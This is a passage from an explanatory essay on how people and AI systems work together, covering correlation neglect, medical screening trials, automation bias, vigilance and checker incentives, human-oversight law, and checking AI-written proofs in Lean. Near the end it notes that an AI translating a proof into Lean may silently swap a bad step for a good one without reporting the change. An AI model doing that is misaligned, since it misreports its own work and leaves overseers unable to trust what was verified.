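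Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect, and experiments suggest that people do it often. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) modelled how it affects a person advised by an AI. In their model, the person estimates a quantity from many small pieces of evidence. Some are available only to the person, some only to the machine, and some to both. (The example of the rare disease is theirs, except for the shadow.)

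Let *h* be the strength of the person's evidence, *m* that of the machine's, and *p* that of what everyone knew beforehand. Strength here means precision, or 1 divided by the variance of the error. Let *λ* be the overlap, the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has. The average squared errors are then

- 1/(*p* + *h*) for the person alone,
- 1/(*p* + *m*) for the machine alone, and
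- 1/*T* + 2*λm*/*T*² for a person who uses the machine's advice but ignores the overlap, where *T* = *p* + *h* + *m*.

The last term is the penalty for overlap, which arises partly because the machine has less to add and partly because the person counts the shared evidence twice. The table gives the errors when *p* and *h* are both 1 and the person already knows half of the machine's evidence.

| Strength of the machine (*m*) | Person alone | Machine alone | Person with machine |
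|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The person always does better with the machine than without it, so there is augmentation in every row. There is complementarity only in the first two. Rearranging Amin and colleagues' formulas shows that the machine alone beats the person with the machine when

2*λm*(*p* + *m*) > *h*(*p* + *h* + *m*).

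In the table, this happens once *m* exceeds about 1.41. If only a quarter of the machine's evidence overlapped, *m* would have to exceed about 2.56. If more than three-quarters overlapped, complementarity would be impossible, and the stronger of the two should work alone. Large overlaps can also prevent augmentation. With an overlap of 70%, any machine weaker than 0.8 makes the person's estimates worse.

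A person who allowed for the overlap would never do worse than the machine alone. When *m* is 1.5, their error would be about 0.38. Amin and colleagues conclude that if machines keep improving and people don't get better at using them, the machine alone will eventually do best. That conclusion follows from the model, but nobody has yet measured the overlap in real work, and the overlap may change. Developers could train a program to predict what doctors tend to miss, which would reduce the overlap, or have it show which of its evidence the doctor has already seen.

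### Dividing the cases instead

People can also give a machine's advice too little weight. In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, an AI model was more accurate than 78% of them by one common measure, but showing them its results didn't improve their accuracy on average. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports this from a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team at Harvard did the study. The results helped when the AI was confident and the radiologist wasn't, and did harm when the AI was uncertain. Rajpurkar proposed letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and giving the rest to radiologists, who would see its advice only if they were unsure.

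People and machines can together beat the better of the two by dividing the cases, without anyone having to weigh two opinions. In the earlier example of 100 letters, the translation program alone makes ten errors, and translators who are wrong 3% of the time make three. If the program correctly identifies the 20 difficult letters and leaves them to the translators, together they make 1.4 errors on average.

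The largest test of a similar question is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists saw the score and the program's marks on suspicious areas.

Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group with two radiologists and no AI, and the AI group had no more false alarms than the other. Interim results had shown a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload, according to the news site ecancer. If workload means the number of readings, it fell from 2 per mammogram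 to about 1.12, so about one mammogram in eight got a second reader.

Detecting more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. A better sign would be a fall in interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, because these include fast-growing cancers and ones that screening missed. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The trial shows that the new arrangement saved a great deal of work without any sign that interval cancers became more common.

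One radiologist with AI did better in most cases than two without it, which is a harder test than the usual one for augmentation. But the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't establish complementarity. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from dividing the cases, because the radiologists also had the AI's advice. The AI never cleared a mammogram by itself, which it would do under Rajpurkar's proposal.

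### What do the experiments leave out?

In most of these trials, somebody had already interviewed the patient, chosen the tests and written a summary of the case. Goh and colleagues therefore warn that their results don't justify letting a model diagnose patients without a doctor. A systematic review that Bentegeac and colleagues cite found that language models beat clinicians in only 33% of direct comparisons, and did so less often when the task was more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of those models are now old, but the review suggests that the AI's lead would be smaller in a clinic than in written cases. A smaller lead would make complementarity more likely, since the 2024 meta-analysis found it mainly where people were better than the AI.

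People in real work often have information that the machine lacks. In one case from O'Sullivan and colleagues, two scans gave different results for how well a patient's heart was pumping, and AMIE concluded that one of them must be wrong. The cardiologist saw from the chart that the patient had been treated between the scans, so both were right. AMIE had no access to the dates. This one fact changed the conclusion, just as learning that someone has a broken leg would change a prediction that they will go to the cinema.

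How much this objection matters depends on how hard it is to give the machine the missing information. A hospital could easily supply the dates of scans, and the assistant in the Spanish study heard everything the patient said. It would be much harder to supply what a doctor has learnt from treating a family for 20 years. But the doctor still has to recognise when that knowledge should change a decision.

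The experiments also leave out responsibility. If the law requires a doctor to make the decision, a hospital can only choose between a doctor with AI and one without it. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* therefore argues that the relevant comparison is with doctors working alone, which is a test of augmentation. That is reasonable for the hospital, but lawmakers also need to know how much accuracy is lost by requiring a doctor. In the kidney trial, doctors with AI missed the right diagnosis in about 20 more cases per hundred than the AI did alone. Having someone who can explain a decision and answer for it may be worth some loss of accuracy, but probably not that much.

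Goals can also change during real work. Graders settle the right answer to a written case in advance, but a patient may decide partway through treatment that avoiding surgery matters more than a complete cure. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) adds that researchers can measure complementarity only afterwards, once they know the right answers. Complementarity may not last when developers update the AI or the kind of case changes. A team can also achieve it on average but make more mistakes with one group of patients, or achieve it and still perform poorly overall, if the person and the AI each do worse alone.

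Ferrario and colleagues also object that complementarity doesn't account for the size of the gain or the work needed to get it. In the example of hospital stays, the best possible combination of independent estimates reduces the standard deviation from 1 day to about 0.89. To get that improvement, a doctor has to estimate how long every patient will stay. A hospital that uses the estimates only to plan its beds would probably do better to use the program alone and let the doctor spend that time with patients.

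## Can a person who only checks be relied on?

In the trials of doctors working with AI, the doctor thought about every case, but in many jobs a program does nearly all the work and the person only has to notice its occasional mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people are poorly suited to this role and that automation makes them less suited to it over time.

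### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants that run continuously, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument has six steps:

1. Designers who think of the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over is the hardest part of the job. Something has already gone wrong, so the plant needs unusual actions and the operator needs more skill than usual.
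3. Operators lose skills they don't use. A practised operator brings a process smoothly to a new level. One who has only been watching may overshoot in both directions, and then can't tell whether the swings come from the fault or from the corrections.
4. Knowledge fades too. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens.
5. The operator also lacks current knowledge. People who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An emergency leaves no time for that.
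6. Until the emergency comes, the operator has to watch for something that hardly ever happens, and nobody does this well for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

The most reliable systems may need the most expensive training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on skills their operators had learnt by controlling plants manually, and that the next generation of operators wouldn't have those skills.

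She called monitoring an "impossible task" for another reason. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge those decisions. This objection is strongest when the computer follows rules that somebody can fully state. On a partly understood problem, people can often recognise a bad answer even if the program is better on average. For example, anyone can spot the error when a translated guacamole recipe lists lawyers instead of avocados.

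Other steps depend on time pressure. A translator who doubts a sentence can take as long as necessary to reread the original, so lacking current knowledge matters little. Someone supervising an AI agent that is already sending emails is much more like a plant operator.

Later research lets us distinguish four ways a checker can fail. People can overlook rare errors, follow wrong suggestions, lose the skill needed for checking, or reject a program that deserves more trust.

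### Overlooking rare errors

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces laboratory research on fading attention to Norman Mackworth in 1948. Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report when it made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. Their performance clearly declined, but they still caught most of the double steps, so Bainbridge's "impossible" is too strong.

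The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the decline in vigilance results largely from the dull tasks experimenters impose. But *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that drivers of automated cars also get worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic conditions.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, just as they do when they have been checking for a long time. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed one, the students missed 51.1% of them,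 although they knew the percentage in advance.

More checkers don't necessarily help. If each of three people independently misses 51.1% of the cancerous cells, a majority vote misses about 52%. Raising the alarm on a single vote would reduce this to about 13% but cause more false alarms.

People may miss rare targets partly because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and asked after a quarter of the trials whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between rare and common targets. The experiment relied on people's reports of their own thoughts, so the link may not be causal.

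None of these experiments involved AI, and checking a translation is different from looking for a letter. But errors become rarer as a program improves, so a checker will probably catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a program's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and the checker's miss rate rises from 10% to 40%. The errors that get through fall from 1% of items to 0.4%, so the better program is still safer, but by a factor of 2.5 rather than 10.

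### Deciding not to look

People also check less on purpose. One user of AI agents interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". Others checked low-stakes work only lightly because errors in it didn't matter much. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians, found that they checked about 70% of the text AI drafted for them. Clinicians with more trust in the tools checked less, and those who had seen errors checked more. They may have skipped some text out of carelessness, or to concentrate on the passages most likely to be wrong.

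An employer who pays for accurate work gives people less and less reason to check as the program improves. Suppose a thorough check costs the checker £1 worth of effort, while a quicker one costs 25p and catches half the errors. The employer can't see the effort, so it pays a bonus for every item that turns out to be right. If the program gets 10% of items wrong, the bonus has to be £10 per item before the quicker check is worth the checker's while. At an error rate of 1% it has to be £100, and at 0.1% it has to be £1,000, because the check so rarely changes the result. (The example assumes that the cost of effort rises with the square of the share of errors caught.)

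In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved that under any such scheme the necessary pay grows without limit as errors become rarer. But their model doesn't allow fines. At an error rate of 0.1%, a fine of £1,000 for each missed error would have the same effect as the bonus but cost the checker only 50p per item on average. A doctor who could be sued over a missed cancer is in roughly this position, unlike a freelancer who labels images for a few pence each.

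### Following a wrong suggestion

Even an attentive checker may accept an error, because the program's answer influences how they see the case. The best-known recent experiment on this automation bias is by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI system. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

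| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions overstates the harm from wrong ones, because right suggestions probably helped the radiologists. For a very experienced radiologist who would rate 75% of mammograms correctly without help, the figures in the table imply that the suggestions would do more good than harm as long as at least 80% of them were right. So automation bias is consistent with the benefits of AI in the Swedish screening trial.

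A program can also mislead by giving no warning. In another study from the same review, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Both studies included far more AI errors than a working system would make, so they could overstate the problem. However, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* notes that readers may be more vigilant when a test contains unusually many cancers, so the results could also understate it.

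People defer to other people's suggestions too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, supposedly by either a colleague or an AI system. The teachers were also given a list of which of the five answers were correct, so they only had to count the correct ones. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved 2.

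When the mark was too harsh, teachers' revised marks were still an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the original, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. The paper's main estimate is that the AI label made the error 22% larger, though the two averages differ by only 14%. The label's effect was much smaller than the error teachers made even when they thought they were correcting a colleague. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

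### Does using a program erode skill?

The most direct evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the system with those done without AI in the three months after.

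*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other measured factors.

Because the study was observational and had no comparison group without AI, critics pointed out that something else might have changed, such as the season or the mix of patients. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors with nearly twice as much work might well find fewer adenomas per examination. The results with AI also fit this explanation. The same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, a lower rate than they had managed without it before, even though a similar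 system raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in a randomised trial.

Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose an ability. If AI did cause the fall, they may have got used to waiting for its prompts, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but the study can't show which of the two happened.

Some pilots have spent years supervising automation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' hand flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. This supports Bainbridge's fourth and fifth steps more than her third. The trouble with mental tasks is also the more worrying result for translators and doctors, whose skills are mostly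 mental.

All these people had learnt their skills before they relied on automation. Woods asked in 1985 whether someone who starts with a machine expert can ever develop the expertise to recognise its mistakes. A student translator who has only corrected machine drafts may never learn to notice what a draft has left out. Finding out would take years, and today's language models have not been in use for long.

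### Rejecting a program that is usually right

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen a forecasting program make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had also seen the program do better. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to errors by a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. They showed 577 people ten examples of its work, of which one, three or five were wrong. The participants could then bid for a chance to use the tool, which earned them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The table compares their average bids with what that chance would be worth if the tool succeeded as often as it did in the examples.

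| Errors in ten examples | Expected reward | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

Bids fell as errors increased, but much less than the expected reward did. People bid too little for the best version and about the right amount for the worst, which doesn't suggest that they overreacted to errors. Some of the underbidding may be reasonable, because participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted that they could. The experiment had no human alternative, so it doesn't test whether people forgive errors more readily when a person makes them.

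The kidney trial gives more direct evidence that people ignore good advice, because doctors often kept a wrong answer after GPT-5 had shown them the right one. It is unknown whether earlier errors by AI had made them suspicious. A remedy for automation bias could make this worse, because a checker who becomes more sceptical will reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

### Cleaning up after a machine

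Kay wrote in 1989 that everything a human collaborator has to do must respect their professionalism and intelligence. Translators should never find themselves "clearing up after an incompetent machine day after day", because they would leave, and there were already too few. Bainbridge described watching a machine as one of the worst types of job, very boring but very responsible. She knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual control.

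Translators' main complaint today is about income. When the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members in January 2024, 36% of the translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. These figures may not apply to the whole profession, because people who have lost work are more likely to answer such a survey and the union's translators mostly work on books.

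How post-editing affects a translator's income depends on how much the per-word rate is discounted. In Terribile's data, post-editors completed 66% more words per hour on average, so a translator paid 60% of the full per-word rate would earn about the same per hour as before. But the effect varies widely by language pair. At that rate, a translator from English into French would earn 38% more per hour, while one from English into Swedish would earn 44% less.

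As machines improve, the work Kay objected to changes from repairing nonsense in every line to searching page after page of good prose for a mistake. In Briva-Iglesias's study, translators preferred the interactive tool because they felt more in control. Letting them shape the translation while it is being written may therefore help, and it also gives them something to do besides watch.

### Which remedies work?

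**If checkers record their own judgement first**, a program's answer should not influence it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people followed wrong advice less often when they had to decide before seeing it, wait for it or ask for it than when it simply came with an explanation. They also liked these arrangements less. But in the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first did no better in the end than those who saw the AI's opinion first.

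Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose that accountants should record an estimate before they see the AI's, but warn that a mistaken first estimate may be hard to give up. They have not yet tested whether this procedure improves accountants' judgements. Someone who works out every answer independently saves no time by using the program, so the procedure makes sense mainly for important cases or for a small sample of cases.

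With **planted errors**, a checker encounters mistakes more often. Computers already insert fake weapons into the X-ray images of luggage that airport screeners check, and the screeners find out immediately afterwards that the weapon wasn't real. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with 102 students who searched for a T among Ls. Targets appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays with planted targets raised the share to 25%, and the students then found more of the real targets without more false alarms.

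In a second experiment, with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. This seriously limits the use of planting for partly understood problems. An airport knows roughly what a gun looks like, but a hospital may not know what kind of mistake its translation program will make next. Planting can also take a lot of work. If a program gets one sentence in 1,000 wrong, somebody would have to add about 110 faulty sentences to every 1,000 to raise the share of faulty sentences to 10%.

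Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to increase a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting the computer. Telling people which errors were planted, as airports do, should reduce this loss of trust. Planted errors also solve the problem of pay. If 5% of the items contain a planted error and the checker gets £20 for each one they find, the quicker check in the earlier example becomes worthwhile at an average cost of 50p per item, however rare the program's own errors are.

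Epping and colleagues tested a related method with 290 people who classified blood cells in online contests. People received feedback on some of the images, for which the answers were known. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among these images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. In another method, the researchers kept the share at 20%, asked for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, averaged nine people's judgements, and used the images with known answers to correct for the tendency to guess too low. This reduced misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms.

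**Regular unaided work** is Bainbridge's remedy for loss of skill. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. The idea is plausible, but the Polish doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, and their detection rate in those still fell. If AI was the cause, even that much unaided work didn't prevent the decline. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to different amounts of unaided work would test this better.

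**Explanations** help less than one might expect. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that many explanations are approximations that a separate method produces after the decision, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same decision. An explanation is more useful if it makes the answer quicker to check. For example, a page citation helps the reader check a summary more than a persuasive paragraph about why the summary is right, which only gives the reader more to read.

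Training and warnings have mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* found the effect its title describes, but its participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task. In a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, those given suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those given sound ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the errors' effect without eliminating it.

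### Laws that require a person to oversee AI

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include marking students' work and selecting job applicants. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for problems, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires the organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority they need.

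Under the law as passed in 2024, most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Whether Article 14 already applies to a particular system depends on the final form of that postponement.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* objects that Article 14 calls for human oversight without examining how AI affects human decisions. This is slightly unfair, because the law mentions automation bias by name. But people who know about a bias can still fall for it, as the trial with trained doctors shows. A school could train its teachers and give them an override button, and they might still leave a student's harsh mark largely uncorrected.

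In a 2022 paper, Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and government, compared 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms with the evidence on how people use such algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies may therefore do harm, because they make it seem safe to adopt a faulty algorithm and let agencies and vendors blame the person overseeing it when something goes wrong.

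Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This seems a better rule than requiring a person in every case. A school could easily test its oversight by giving teachers a sample of wrong marks and counting how many they correct. It would have to repeat the test, because teachers' attention and skill can decline as they use the system.

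### Responsibility without authority

Overseers may also have less power than their title suggests. According to Woods, a doctor who refers a patient to a specialist generally hands over both the decision and the responsibility for it, whereas a machine expert takes over most of the decision but leaves its user responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

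According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a doctor who follows a computer's wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, and one who rejects a right recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. In September 2026, the medical ethicist Daniel Sokol reported that the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

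There are still good reasons to keep a person answerable when doing so doesn't improve accuracy. A patient or a student can ask that person for reasons, present facts the program didn't have and appeal against the decision. Someone who must defend the results also has a motive to insist on a better program. Huang and colleagues therefore separate the requirement for a responsible accountant from the question of whether the accountant makes the estimate more accurate. This distinction stops an organisation from presenting a signature as evidence that somebody has found the errors.

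The answerable person may not have to be the one who looks at each case. A widely used American program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, ran in hundreds of hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A nurse who sees one alert at a time can't discover how many cases the program misses, but the managers who bought it can commission an evaluation and switch it off.

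## How can work be checked when nobody can check all of it?

The researchers who evaluated the sepsis program could tell which of its alerts were right because hospital records showed which patients later developed sepsis. People who oversee other programs may have no such records and often have far more output than they can read. How they can check it depends on how anyone could tell whether an answer is right. The table lists the main possibilities, ordered roughly from least to most work.

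| What shows whether an answer is right | Example | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A program can check every answer | A mathematical proof in a formal language | Make sure the program checks the right thing |
| A person can check any answer, but not all of them | 10,000 translated letters | Check a random sample |
| Only experts can judge, and they may disagree | A research proposal | Compare expert opinions |
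| Only the consequences show it | A change to a large piece of software | Wait, and limit the damage meanwhile |

Many jobs need more than one kind of check. A program can confirm that every number in an English letter to a patient also appears in the German version, but only a reader can judge whether the letter will frighten the patient.

### What does a proof checker guarantee?

Mathematics is best suited to checking by program because a proof settles a mathematical claim, whereas an empirical claim needs an experiment, as King notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). A proof checker tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Somebody writes the theorem and its proof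 in Lean's formal language, and a part of Lean called the kernel checks the steps. Lean rejects the proof if any step is invalid, regardless of who wrote it or whether anybody understands it.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two calculations on square tables of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both add up all the products that contain one number from each row and column, but the determinant gives half the products a minus sign. A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that gives the determinant in a few thousand steps, but nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent.

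The proofs establish that no such method exists, at least among methods that only add and multiply. If the number of steps grew like a fixed power of *n*, the size of the table, its logarithm would grow in proportion to log *n*. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof shows the logarithm growing at least as fast as (log *n*)^(4/3). OpenAI's proof gives a power of 5/4, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both powers are greater than 1, so either proof rules out a fixed power of *n*.

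Faisal reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026) that Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and the Lean version has roughly 73,000 lines. Nobody has to follow every line to know that the steps are valid. Aaronson considers the Lean check a much stronger guarantee than journals normally demand. Expert readers can miss serious errors for a long time. László Babai's fast method for deciding whether two networks have the same structure stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found one in it.

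The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. AI agents turned out to be very good at finding them, and Lean's developers published two reports on such bugs in August 2026. In response, Lean now comes with four extra kernels, so users can have several programs recheck the same proof (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of the four, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that it accepts no contradictions, provided that ordinary set theory contains none. A false theorem would have to get past all the kernels a user runs, which is much less likely than getting past one.

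The checks on the Riemann hypothesis show how little of this work now requires judgement. Levent Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
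2. Dozens of people ran the code and got the same result.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several kernels, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Computers did nearly all of the last three. The experts' part was to read the statement.

### Is it the theorem that people meant?

No proof checker can establish whether a statement is the intended one, so experts have to check that. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of Lean's manual, *The Lean Language Reference*, warns that Lean can establish only that the statement has been proved. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* if *n* is at least 3 and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version that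 looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This kind of mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failure will draw attention to it. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. If someone typed "*n* = 3" instead of "*n* ≥ 3", Lean would accept a proof of a case that mathematicians have known since the eighteenth century.

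Both kinds of mistake could happen with VP ≠ VNP. In a number system where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A formal statement about the permanent that didn't exclude such systems would be false, and Lean would reject any attempted proof. If instead the definition of a calculation didn't allow intermediate results to be reused, calculations would have to repeat work, and it would be easier to prove that the permanent takes many steps. Lean would accept that proof with no indication that the theorem was weaker than the one Valiant had in mind.

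How much people have to read therefore depends on the statement and its definitions, not the length of the proof. Anthropic's Claude produced 13 million lines in 11 days when it wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, according to Anthropic. By contrast, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions when Xena described it, because Mathlib didn't yet contain the necessary concepts. Anyone who wants to be sure that statement is right has to read those definitions, even before there is a proof.

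One way to catch bad definitions is to prove simple facts about them. The repository *Formal Conjectures* has a category of "test statements" for this purpose. For example, the permanent of a table with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4 should be 10. If the definition gives −2, it wrongly includes the minus sign from the determinant.

Readers also need to know whether a formal proof covers the result that its paper announces. In autumn 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily assume so. Sometimes the difference is small. In October OpenAI and Anthropic both disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that no method for a certain logic problem is much faster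 than trying every combination. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI's paper gives a slightly faster method than the one its Lean proof covers, though either is fast enough to refute the hypothesis.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the proof in OpenAI's paper. An AI that translates a written proof into Lean succeeds if Lean accepts the result, so it may replace a bad step with a good one without reporting the change. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve.

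That general result gives little reason to doubt the theorem itself, because an expert can usually read a short formal statement and see what it means. But a Lean proof doesn't show that the accompanying explanation is right, and other mathematicians learn from the explanation. Kay would have recognised the problem of a correct answer when the reasons given for it may be wrong.

With a proof checker, people need to judge the statement being proved rather than the proof. This saves a lot of work if the statement is short, but it does not help if nobody can write the statement, as with the requirement that a French sentence and its English translation mean the same thing.

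### Tests and other incomplete checks

Programmers usually rely on tests instead of proofs. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. Suppose a program meant to identify leap years counts every year divisible by four. It is right about every year from 1901 to 2099, so it passes tests for 2023, 2024 and 2028. It wrongly counts 1900 and 2100 as leap years, but the tests catch this error only if the person writing them thinks to include such a year.

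In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Jiawei Liu and colleagues took a standard set of programming problems for language models and added about 80 times as many tests. The models' success rates fell by up to 29% because the added tests caught errors in many programs that had passed the original ones. A proof about the leap-year program would cover every year, but someone would first have to state the full rule, and anyone who knows that rule would also know to test 1900.

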